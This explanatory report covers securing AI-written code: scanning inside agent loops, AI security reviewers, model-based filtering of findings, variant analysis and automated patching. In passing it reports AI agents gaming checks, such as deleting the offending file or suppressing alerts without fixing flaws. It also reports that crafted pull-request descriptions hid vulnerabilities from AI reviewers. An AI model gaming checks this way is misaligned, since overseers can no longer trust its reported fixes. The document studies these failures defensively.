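Wynter found that the agent also used a cruder method, deleting the new file that contained the violation. The checker normally warns the agent when a file from the pull request disappears. With that warning switched off, Sonnet removed the feature in 29 of 125 runs, up from two. A measure that checks only whether the violation is gone would count all of these removals as successes.

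Rerunning the scanner can't catch edits that silence an alert without fixing the flaw. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an automatic repair tool that reruns the original analysis to confirm that a fix closes the alert before it opens a pull request. That is a sensible first check, but a well-placed suppression could pass it. A team should also rerun the functional tests, try to exploit the repaired code where possible, and have a person approve every new suppression or deleted file.

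### Faster scans and newer rules

Scan time matters most inside the agent's loop, where teams may be tempted to switch off a slow scanner. Incremental scanning shortens the wait by reusing earlier results and analysing only the parts of the code that a change affects, as GitHub Next's *Incremental CodeQL* describes. Since March 2026, CodeQL has built a small database for the changed code in a pull request and combined it with a stored database of the rest.

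GitHub (2026) measured the speedup across more than 100,000 repositories. For projects whose full scan took over seven minutes, it averaged 70% for Python and JavaScript, 51% for Java and only 8% for C#. In June, GitHub (2026) added C/C++, with a speedup of 46% for such projects, and Go, with 25%. If 70% means time saved, a ten-minute scan now takes three minutes, but if it means 1.7 times the speed, the scan takes about six. The speedup applies only to CodeQL's default set of queries, so a team that adds its own rules may lose it.

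However fast a scanner runs, it misses flaws it has no rule for. When a new web framework appears, a scanner has no list of its functions that read user input or run queries, so tainted data can pass through unnoticed until somebody writes the rules. Agents may adopt the framework long before those rules exist.

Vendors update their rules. In July 2026, CodeQL added a check for prompt injection and support for a new version of Kotlin, according to AInauten's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection*. The same month, AInauten reported that GitHub had started showing AI-generated findings for languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't support. A team should rescan the whole code base after each update.

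### The terms of the backlog that scanning changes

In the backlog formula, the choice of scanner and rules sets recall (r) and false positives per change (p). Better rules raise r, and removing noisy rules lowers p. *QASecClaw* (2026) and other systems that filter findings with a language model can also lower p. Scanning inside the agent's loop lowers the number of flaws per submitted change (f), but only for flaws that the scanner can find. Scanning doesn't affect the number of changes (C) or the analysts' capacity (T).

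Suppose the invented company with 200 changes a day runs its scanner inside the agents' loop as well as on pull requests. Suppose also that its agents clear 80% of all alarms, true and false, before submitting, but in one of every ten real cases they silence the warning without fixing the flaw.

| Per day | Scan on pull requests only | Scan inside the loop too |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in submitted code | 10 | 5.7 |
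| Findings for the analysts | 66 | 13 |
| Real flaws among those findings | 6 | 1.2 |
| Flaws that the scanner doesn't report | 4 | 4.5 |
| Edits made because of false alarms | 0 | 48 |

The two analysts can clear 36 findings a day, so their backlog would start to shrink. Submitted code would have 43% fewer flaws, but the number that nobody is alerted to would rise slightly. The scanner's recall on pull requests would drop from 60% to about 21% because the agents would already have removed most of the flaws it can find.

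All 48 edits change code that had no flaw, and BaxBench shows that such edits can stop a program from working. The company would need to rerun its functional tests after every edit an agent makes in response to the scanner.

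## Using AI reviewers and confirming what they report

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads code for flaws, usually with tools for searching the repository and running programs. It can find a missing permission check that no scanner rule describes, because it can infer from the rest of the application that, for example, each order belongs to one customer. It can also describe a convincing attack that doesn't work, so a team needs a way to confirm what it reports. The team also needs to estimate what the reviewer misses.

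### A review from start to finish

A review of the YAML importer could go through six steps.

1. State what the software must protect. This statement, called a threat model, covers who can reach the application, what each of them may see or change, and which inputs nobody should trust. For the importer, it would say that any customer can upload an archive and that no upload may create files outside the import folder.
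2. Propose a flaw that is specific enough to be wrong. "A tag in an uploaded file can create a Java object of the attacker's choice" is testable, while "the parsing looks unsafe" is not.
3. Trace the attack through the code. The reviewer follows the uploaded text from the web request to the parser and looks for anything that would stop the attack, such as a filter for tags.
4. Build a proof-of-concept exploit. In an isolated container with no real data or passwords, the reviewer starts the application, uploads a file whose tag creates a marker file, and checks whether the marker exists.
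5. Merge duplicates. If three upload pages call one parsing function, their three reports need one repair. If agents copied the parser call into three services, the merged report has to list all three places.
6. Report the location, the attack, the evidence and the severity to a person.

Building a working exploit is the most important step for removing false positives, because the earlier steps produce only an argument, and a language model can argue plausibly for a flaw that doesn't exist. Theori kept about 5% of its raw detections after merging duplicates and requiring working exploits.

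An exploit can still mislead if the reviewer passes hostile text directly to the parsing function, because success shows that the function is dangerous but not that a customer can reach it. The exploit should use the same route and kind of account that a real attacker would, and it should fail once the flaw is fixed.

A failed exploit proves little, because the reviewer may have set up the application wrongly or tried only one spelling of the tag.

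### Flaws that are hard to confirm by attack

Missing permission rules are easy to exploit, but the result alone doesn't show whether access should have been denied. When a request for another customer's order succeeds, the reviewer needs to know that orders are private before it can call the result a breach.

Some real flaws are hard to confirm by demonstrating an attack. Reviewers may all agree that a password store uses an outdated hash (a one-way scrambling of each password), but recovering a password from it could take more computing time than the review allows. Some timing flaws appear only once in thousands of attempts, and other flaws need a payment service or a production setting that the test container doesn't have.

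A team that discards every finding without an exploit will miss some real flaws. It is safer to mark those findings as unconfirmed and send them to a person with the trace.

### Products from the AI laboratories

OpenAI's Codex Security closely follows the steps above. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, it builds a threat model of the repository, searches past and new commits for likely flaws, tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated container, and proposes a patch. It saves the commands, output and test results as evidence. If it fails to reproduce a flaw, the finding stays in the results labeled as unvalidated, so a team should check the label before assigning work.

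Anthropic's Claude Security also writes a threat model, scans the whole code base once and then scans new commits. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes a multi-stage verification in which Claude reviews its own findings, but doesn't mention running an exploit. A project can cover up to eight repositories, which helps with flaws that involve several services. Under the terms, customers may not scan other people's code, such as open-source projects, unless it is part of their own code base.

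| | Codex Security | Claude Security |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Research preview for several paid ChatGPT plans | Public beta for Enterprise customers |
| Confirmation | Tries to reproduce the flaw in a container | Reviews its own findings in several stages |
| First scan | Hours, or days for large repositories | Minutes or hours |
| Price | By tokens used | By tokens used, on top of an Enterprise plan and a premium seat for each user |

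OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page confirms that the price is based on tokens. A buyer can't tell from this what one scan will cost, so a team should try a single repository first. Anthropic lets customers set a spending limit and is offering eligible organisations up to $25,000 a month in credits for two months, until the end of 2026.

Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes a simpler option, a GitHub action that reviews each new pull request and posts possible security problems as comments. Google's comparable agents are Big Sleep, which searches for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which repairs them.

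The companies' accuracy figures are hard to use. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* (March 2026) reports that the false positive rate fell by more than 50% during the beta. That could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%, and people doing triage would have a much larger share of false reports to dismiss at 40% than at 5%. The post also reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in about 1.2 million commits, or about one serious finding per 106 commits. At that rate, the invented company with 200 changes a day would get about two a day, if each change were one commit. The post doesn't include the share of these findings that were real.

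OpenAI's only published recall figure is for an earlier version of its agent. *Introducing Aardvark* (October 2025) reports that this version found 92% of known and deliberately added vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories. A buyer can't conclude much from that figure without the number of flaws, their types or the number of false alarms.

Anthropic's help page gives no accuracy rate for Claude Security, but the product scans with Claude Mythos models, and Project Glasswing provides figures for one of them, Mythos Preview. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated High or Critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were valid and 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. Six outside security firms did most of the assessment, which makes this the best-checked figure from either company. VulnCheck doubts a later claim of 91.4% because Anthropic's public ledger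 had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. None of these percentages measures how many flaws the model missed.

Independent evidence for Codex Security consists mostly of individual cases. OpenAI's launch post lists 14 CVEs in projects such as GnuTLS and GOGS. These show that the tool can find real flaws in widely used software, but not how often its reports are right.

### Letting a model filter scanner findings

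A less expensive way to use AI review is to have a rule-based scanner flag possible flaws and a model filter out the false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested this on the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 short Java programs, of which 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 only look vulnerable. Between them, four scanners flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. Xiong and Zhang then gave the alerts to three agent harnesses, each run with three different models.

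The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, cut the share of safe programs still flagged to 6.3%. It also dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities it assessed (314 of 1,411).

*QASecClaw* used the same benchmark with one scanner, Semgrep, and one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus. False positives fell from 560 to 64, and only 40 of 1,273 true findings were lost. According to the recall figures, 33 of those 40 were trust boundary violations, where a program stores unchecked user input among data it trusts.

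| Weakness class | Real flaws dismissed by Claude Sonnet 4 | True findings dismissed in QASecClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% | 0% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% | 0% |
| Command injection | 2.4% | 2% |
| Insecure cookie | 50% | 0% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77% | 49% |
| Weak cryptography | 77% | 1% |
| Weak hashing | 85% | 3% |

The percentages in the last column come from rounded recall figures. The two systems differed in their models, prompts and ways of counting alerts, so it isn't clear why only one of them dismissed the cryptographic flaws. Xiong and Zhang suggest that Claude treated such alerts as advice about good practice instead of exploitable flaws. Before letting a model dismiss findings, a team should measure how many real flaws it dismisses in each weakness class.

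In real projects too, an AI reviewer that recognises nearly all false alarms can dismiss most of the real vulnerabilities. Xiong and Zhang highlight in their abstract that GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness recognised 93.3% of the false alarms in a sample of 50 CodeQL alerts from Java projects. The study's percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities it judged. DeepSeek's model in the same harness recognised only 39% of the false alarms but dismissed no real vulnerabilities. Both samples are tiny, and one person labelled most of the alerts.

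In a newer C/C++ sample, also of 50 alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 21 of 22 false alarms when it could search the repository and open files, but only eight when it received just the flagged file and the alert. It still recognised only eight when it received, all at once, the exact files that the agent had opened. The sample includes alerts about unused variables and similar minor problems, so it is weaker evidence about dangerous flaws than about checking facts across files.

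DeepSeek performed worse when it had more freedom to work as an agent than when it answered directly. In 145 cases, it correctly dismissed a false alarm when answering directly but called the same alarm real when working as an agent. As an agent, it had often moved on to other complaints about the program, such as error messages that reveal too much. A prompt for filtering false alarms should therefore request a verdict on one named flaw, with other concerns collected separately.

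Filtering costs little compared with an analyst's time. Claude in SWE-agent cost about $0.15 per alert, which would come to about $10 a day for the invented company's 66 daily findings. If the benchmark's rates applied there, the filter would keep about 4 of the 60 false findings and 4.7 of the 6 real ones. The two analysts can clear 36 findings a day, so they could check everything the filter kept and confirm 4.7 real flaws a day, compared with 3.3 without the filter.

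They would also have time to check about 27 of the 57 dismissed findings, bringing the total to about 5.3. A team should use the model to sort the queue and have analysts check the dismissed findings last, because deleting them would lose 1.3 real flaws a day. If the model crashes or returns nonsense, the findings should stay in the queue, as they did in QASecClaw.

### Reviewers that trust reassurance

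A reviewer has reason to inspect the code after a false alarm, but may look elsewhere after a false reassurance. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this with pairs of C/C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. Their analysis program wrote notes about each function, for example that the code checks an index before using it. The researchers then falsified some of the notes. False reassurances described a missing check as present, and false alarms described an existing check as missing. Reading the function was enough to disprove either one.

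The study covers 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits. DeepSeek's chat model detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. Detection fell by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. With them, the DeepSeek model cleared 79% of the repaired functions, up from 67%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

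The models could often detect the false assurances but didn't check for them. The DeepSeek model disputed 28% of them during an audit. When the researchers prompted it in a separate call to check each note against the code, it refuted 76%, about the same share as for false alarms.

Instructions in the audit prompt did not reliably help. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only about 8 points on new ones, which could be due to chance. Using a separate call to check the notes, and showing the reviewer which were refuted, raised detection from 54% to 66% on 300 unseen pairs. A second model gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

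The notes were artificial and the models saw each function alone, so the size of the effect in a real repository is uncertain. Still, a team that runs a scanner before an AI reviewer should be careful about telling the reviewer that the scan was clean. The coding agent's own comments, such as "path already validated", can have the same effect. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which crafted pull-request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers. The reviewer should first see the code without the agent's explanation, then check any claim of safety as a separate task.

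### Who should review the code

A different model in a fresh session is the best default, although none of these studies compared all three options on the same code.

The agent that wrote the code is the easiest reviewer to use, because it already has the task in its context. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, agents asked about bugs often recognised a flaw they had just written. But the same context also contains the reasoning that led to the flaw. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which models generally failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. The agent's review is useful as a first pass, but a clean result shouldn't count as approval.

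Starting a fresh session with the same model removes the earlier reasoning. The separate checking call is some evidence that this helps, since the same model caught more false claims when checking was its only task, but those claims came from a tool, not from the model's own code. The model also keeps the same tendencies in a fresh session, so one that doesn't treat a password setting as secret when writing code may make the same mistake when reviewing it.

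A different model may make different mistakes. The models in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* often wrote secure code for different tasks, though writing secure code isn't the same skill as reviewing it. Two reviewers that each miss 25% of flaws would together miss about 6% if their mistakes were independent, and 25% if they missed the same ones. The true figure is probably in between. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, and Kordonsky and colleagues found that even models from different developers had many predictable flaws in common. A model from a second developer is therefore the better choice, but the two models' approvals are still not independent.

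A new reviewer can also look better than it is if it simply flags more code. In Liu and Gao's audits without notes, DeepSeek's chat model detected 45% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 27% of the repaired ones. A DeepSeek model with reasoning enabled detected 78% but failed to clear 64% of the repaired ones. It was no better at distinguishing the two kinds of function.

### What people still have to decide

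People should write or at least correct the threat model. Anthropic explains that Claude writes it from the code, so it can miss how a company deploys the software and which risks the company has accepted. Worse, a model could mistake a flaw in the code for intended behavior. If an application lets every customer read every invoice, the model could treat this as intended and report nothing. Someone who knows the business should write down who may see what before the AI reviewer reads the code.

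Architecture also needs human judgement, because a design can be risky even when no single line of code is faulty. Lovable's design, for example, was safe only if each owner had set up the right database rules. An AI reviewer can list the rules missing from one application, but the people responsible have to decide whether thousands of applications should depend on their owners to set up such rules.

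People should also control which findings are dismissed. Claude Security doesn't show a dismissed finding in later scans, so one mistaken dismissal can hide a real flaw permanently. A second person should regularly check a sample of dismissed findings, especially those marked as accepted risks.

### Planting flaws to test the reviewer

To measure a reviewer's recall, a team can add known flaws to a private copy of its code. Each flaw needs a working attack to show that it is real. The copy should include safe code that resembles the flaws and leave out the Git history and anything else that reveals the edits. A finding counts only if the flaw and its location are both correct. Anthropic says that two scans of the same code can return different results, so the team should run the test several times.

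Suppose a team plants 40 flaws and the reviewer finds 30:

| Type of flaw | Planted | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Path traversal | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Weak cryptography | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Access control | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 75% |

The reviewer misses some flaws the team cares about, particularly in access control. Because the test used only 40 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for overall recall is wide, from about 60% to 86%. For access control, it runs from about 14% to 69%, so the team should plant more flaws of that type before relying on that recall estimate.

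The 75% applies only to this mixture. If 60% of the flaws in the team's real code involve access control, 20% injection, 10% path traversal and 10% weak cryptography, the same reviewer would find about 56% of them:

0.6 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.56

The share of planted flaws found, 30 of the 40, also doesn't measure false alarms, because a reviewer that flagged every function would find all 40. The team should count how many of the safe lookalikes the reviewer flagged and how many of its other reports were real.

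The test also does not show that ten flaws remain in the real code. If the reviewer also found 15 real flaws that nobody had planted, a recall of 75% would suggest a total of 20, with five still hidden. A recall of 56% would suggest a total of about 27, with 12 hidden. Both estimates assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones of the same type. Real flaws are probably harder to find, because people tend to plant flaws they already know how to describe, so the team should treat these estimates as minimums.

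The team should repeat the test with new flaws whenever the vendor changes the model or someone edits the reviewer's instructions. Running a second reviewer on the same copy also shows how often the two miss the same flaws. If each finds 30 of the 40 and their mistakes are independent, both would miss only two or three flaws. If they miss the same ten, the second reviewer does not improve recall.

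## Fixing a flaw and every copy of it

A confirmed finding describes one place in the code. If agents have copied the flaw, repairing that place does not fix the other copies. Security teams call the search for those copies variant analysis.

Suppose a company has 300 repositories, and a reviewer has shown that a customer can attack one service's import feature through the unsafe YAML loader that Kimi-K3 used. Forty services have the same flaw, but the team doesn't know it yet. These counts are invented.

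### Describing the flaw

The team first works out the cause, because the exploit shows only one way to reach it. Here, customer-supplied text reaches a loader that can create objects of almost any class. This description also covers tags that nobody has tried yet and services that receive YAML other than by upload. If the team instead described the flaw as "the importer accepts the `FileWriter` tag", it would probably write a filter for that tag.

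The next step is a query that matches the cause. A first version in CodeQL could be this short:

```ql
import java

from MethodCall call
where
  call.getMethod().hasName("load") and
  call.getMethod().getDeclaringType()
    .hasQualifiedName("org.yaml.snakeyaml", "Yaml")
select call, "Check which loader this call uses."
```

This query finds direct calls to the library's `load` method, whatever the programmer named the variables. It also reports calls that use the safe loader, so the team adds a condition to exclude them. The team adds another condition that requires outside data to reach the call. Each condition removes false alarms but can also exclude real copies of the flaw. Before searching widely, the team checks that the query reports the known flaw and no longer reports it once someone has repaired the code.

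### Searching 300 repositories

The quickest way to find copies of a flaw is to search for matching text. Exact-copy detection finds identical pieces of code, usually ignoring spacing and comments. Near-copy detection also finds copies with renamed variables or a few changed lines. Both work without building the program, but they miss code that does the same thing and is written very differently. They also have trouble telling a vulnerable copy from a repaired one, since the two may differ by a single line.

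A CodeQL query can match code that looks different from the original. GitHub's *Multi-repository variant analysis* describes a feature that runs one query on up to 1,000 repositories, and a team can select every repository its organisation owns. The search covers only repositories with a stored CodeQL database, which GitHub builds from the default branch, so it misses copies in unmerged pull requests and in older releases that customers still run. According to *CodeQL Database Availability*, large searches are feasible only after a company has set up CodeQL across all the target repositories. Trail of Bits' *Introducing mrva, a terminal-first approach to CodeQL multi-repo variant analysis* (2025) describes a tool that runs the same kind of search on the user's machine.

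An agent can search by meaning, so it might find a service that the query above would miss because the service reads settings with a different library that has the same weakness. But Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, warns that general coding agents pursue one hypothesis at a time and fill their memory after reading a small part of a real repository. Giving each repository its own session, with the same written description of the flaw, should reduce the problem.

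In the example, the three searches overlap but none of them finds everything:

| Search (invented counts) | Services reported | Confirmed by exploit | Not found by the searches above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the call | 26 | 19 | 19 |
| CodeQL query | 37 | 31 | 14 |
| Agents searching by meaning | 15 | 12 | 7 |

Together the searches find 52 different services, and the exploit works in 40 of them. Nine others load only files the developers wrote. The last three won't start in the test environment, so they stay on the list as unconfirmed.

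Akhoundali and colleagues used a very similar procedure to search public code for the insecure JavaScript file server that people had been copying since 2010. They searched GitHub for the names of library functions, which change less between copies than a programmer's own variable names, and found 40,546 projects. Semgrep flagged 8,397 files. The researchers' software could not start 3,908 of these, and its attacks worked on 1,756 of the remaining 4,489. The true number of vulnerable projects is probably higher, because the software never attacked nearly half of the flagged files.

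### Ranking the matches and testing the patches

The team ranks the 40 services by who can reach the loader. Six accept files from anyone on the internet, 14 only from logged-in customers, and 20 only from staff or other internal systems. The team repairs the first six before the others and can switch off their import features until the repairs are ready. If any of the services are open source, attackers can learn from one published repair what to look for in the others, so the team should release those repairs together.

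An agent then drafts a patch for each service that switches to the safe loader. Each patch has to pass three tests:

1. The exploit works on the old code, fails on the patched code, and works again when the team removes the patch. The last run guards against a test that "passed" because the server had stopped working.
2. Other attacks on the same weakness fail too, including differently written tags and every other route by which a file can reach the loader.
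3. The functional tests pass, and ordinary settings files still load.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) applied the first test to patches that an agent wrote for 23 findings. All 23 passed, and the median patch changed eight lines. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the agent reported the test results itself and only 11 of the findings came from an independent project.

| Stage (invented counts) | Services |
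|---|---|
| Exploit confirmed | 40 |
| First patch stops the original exploit | 38 |
| It also stops the other attacks | 33 |
| It also passes the functional tests | 29 |
| The service's owner merges it within a week | 24 |
| The repaired version is running everywhere after a week | 21 |

A team that tested only the original exploit would have accepted nine bad patches. Five of them leave a second way to exploit the flaw, and four break services whose old settings files depend on the dangerous feature. Someone has to convert those files before the safe loader can work.

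Older releases also need the fix, but their code may differ too much for the same patch to apply. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), the best system, PortGPT, successfully ported fixes to other versions in 36 of 45 cases that the researchers could test by running the code. None of the systems could build the program or try the exploit while porting a fix, so an agent that can do both might do better.

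### Why a patch can stop the exploit and leave the flaw

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, describe a human repair that left a gap for more than nine years. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and an entry named `../escape.txt` could land outside the intended folder. In 2016 the project added a check that the final path starts with the folder's path. That stopped the reported attack. But the check compared characters instead of folder names:

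```text
Permitted folder:  /tmp/x/target
Attacker's file:   /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
```

The second path starts with the full text of the first, so it passed the check. The 2025 repair adds a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing. Iranmanesh and colleagues found the same incomplete check in other projects' official fixes. A team that copies one patch into 40 services can likewise spread a flawed repair.

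One system has an agent write an exploit and a second agent write a patch. The first agent then attacks the patched program, and every exploit that works becomes a test for the final patch. Across 101 known C/C++ and Java vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a new working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had stopped the first one.

The researchers also tested the patches against attacks hidden from both agents. The system's extra rounds helped it block more of these attacks than Claude Code did in a single attempt, though not all. Among attacks that the official fix stops, the system's patches blocked 84.7% and Claude Code's blocked 78.1%. Among attacks that still worked after the official fix, the figures were 62.5% and 42.1%.

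Another common mistake is to repair the place where the program crashes instead of the place where the error starts. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler packed a function's arguments wrongly, and code that later read them crashed. An agent added a check at the crash, which stopped the supplied exploit. But the compiler still made the mistake, other routines could still crash, and some harmless programs silently got wrong answers.

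A patch can also block valid input. PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two ends, once crashed on `range(9.9, [])`. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares the developers' fix with a stricter one that reports an error unless both values are text. Both stop the crash and pass the tests that existed at the time, but the stricter one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept. A patch for the YAML loader would make the same mistake if it refused every file containing a tag, because some standard tags only mark a value as a number or text.

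*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that two patches can block the same exploits and pass the same functional tests and fuzzing even though only one fixes the cause. Expert review usually catches the difference, but it takes too much labour for a large backlog. If one flaw has 40 copies, an expert can review the first patch closely and then check how each of the other 39 differs from it.

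### How well automated repair works

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for systems that use AI to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. It ended in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

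DARPA's widely quoted cost of about $152 per task covers more than patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could also be an exploit or a verdict on a scanner's report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That figure overstates the cost of a single repair because it includes the cost of finding the flaws, and because several teams often repaired the same one.

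In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues studied the contest afterwards and ran Claude Code, with a model available at the time, on the same flaws. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of them (38%) wrong. The share judged wrong was 16% for the winner, Team Atlanta, and 21% for the runner-up. The results in Team Atlanta's own account, *ATLANTIS* (2025), look somewhat worse. The team submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and got credit for 31. Two other finalists had most of their patches rejected, largely because they submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks.

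Running the model in the Claude Code test cost about $120, while checking the patches took a person-week. Most of the budget for automated repair will probably go to checking.

The program shadowsocks had five planted overflows that followed the same pattern in one long function. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together, including some they had no exploit for.

For the more recent PatchBench, Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 C/C++ tasks, limiting most agents to $5 per task. They tried each patch against other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version.

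| Agent | Stops the supplied exploit | Also stops related exploits | Also keeps the program working correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Team Atlanta's system with both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

These tasks are harder than average because the researchers chose flaws that are properly fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes. They also altered the code so that an agent could not reproduce a published fix. On an older benchmark without these precautions, a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. The success rate on a company's everyday flaws could well be higher than 59%, but testing patches only against the supplied exploit clearly overstates it.

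Half of the Codex patches that stopped the exploit but failed later checks had only added a narrow check near the crash. Others changed what the program did, and one agent stopped a network tool from crashing by deleting the feature that crashed. New memory errors on harmless inputs were rare, at about 4%, but a repair can also add another kind of flaw. When Akhoundali and colleagues first asked chatbots to fix the file server, some patches printed the requested address in the reply, which could allow cross-site scripting.

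Raising the agent's spending limit from $5 to $25 helped little, lifting Codex from 59.2% to 61.5%. The whole test cost about $6,500, or roughly $2.80 per attempt. Better instructions may be a cheaper improvement. In Le and colleagues' tests, telling an agent how to build and test a C/C++ project raised the share of patches that stopped the exploit by about 20%.

Google's CodeMender is the best-known repair agent in regular use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months. Since July 2026, Google has also attached CodeMender's patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, explain that these patches cover only memory-safety flaws in C and C++, and that Google engineers review each one before a maintainer sees it. Google hasn't said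 how many patches its engineers or the maintainers reject, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 72 accepted fixes.

### Correcting the source

The team should correct whatever produced the flaw before finishing the 40 repairs. If agents create three new services a week from a faulty starter project and the repairs take four weeks, the company will have 12 new copies of the flaw by the time they are done.

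In the example, 27 of the services came from one starter project, eight imitated an older service, and five share only the model that wrote them. The team needs to switch the starter project to the safe loader and delete any rule in its instruction file that recommends the unsafe one. Repairing the older service removes the bad example. For the last five, the team can add a short rule to the instruction files and have the build reject the unsafe loader everywhere. The team then asks an agent to build an import feature in about ten fresh sessions to see whether the flaw returns.

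Correcting the starter project doesn't change services that already exist, because each has its own copy of the code. If the team instead moves the loader into a shared library, the next repair needs one code change and 40 upgrades.

### Records of where code came from

Recording where each change came from speeds up both the search and the correction. The record should include the agent, the model version, the harness, the session, and the versions of the starter project and instruction files. With these records, the team could within minutes list every service made from the faulty starter project, and test those first.

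The list is also a way to check the query. If the records show 30 services made from the faulty version and the query finds only 24, someone should read the other six to see whether their owners have already replaced the loader or the query is too narrow. Records can't replace the search, though, because they don't show which code an agent or a person copied by hand.

Git already keeps some of this information. A co-author line may name the agent, and the repository's history shows which version of a shared instruction file was in place at the time. The repository doesn't normally record the developer's prompt or any personal instruction file.

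Nobody has measured how often companies lack these records, but the public evidence suggests that gaps are common. Georgia Tech's tracker undercounts agents' flaws partly because many agents leave no trace in their commits. Even Team Atlanta, which built its own repair system, couldn't tell which of its agents had written five of its 42 plausible patches, because the logs were cut short. A team can't recover a missing prompt or model version later, so the harness should save both with every change.

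### Waiting for maintainers and users

Akhoundali and colleagues had about 1,600 patches that passed their automatic checks. They mostly limited their reports to maintained projects with more than five stars. They gave 464 projects the full details, and 63 of them (14%) fixed the flaw. Maintainers accepted 46 of the 433 pull requests. Some who declined said the code was only for testing, and two assumed the report was spam.

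Private, hand-written reports did better, with 13 of 31 projects making the repair. These reports went to the most popular projects, which probably have more active maintainers, so the personal approach may not explain the difference. The researchers avoided public reports to popular projects because attackers could have watched where they posted.

More patches won't necessarily help maintainers. Kilian and Ingram write that many projects have received AI-generated patches that took more effort to review than they were worth, and Google sends no such patches to projects that restrict AI code. Patching is easier for a company with 40 services of its own because it can tell each owner to review the patch by a certain date, but each owner still has to understand the change.

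Then users have to install the repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run DARPA's contest, as saying health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. An agent that drafts a patch in 45 minutes can remove only a small part of that wait. In the example, three of the 24 merged repairs are not running everywhere after a week because customers install those services themselves. The team should keep each case open until the exploit fails against the version people are using.
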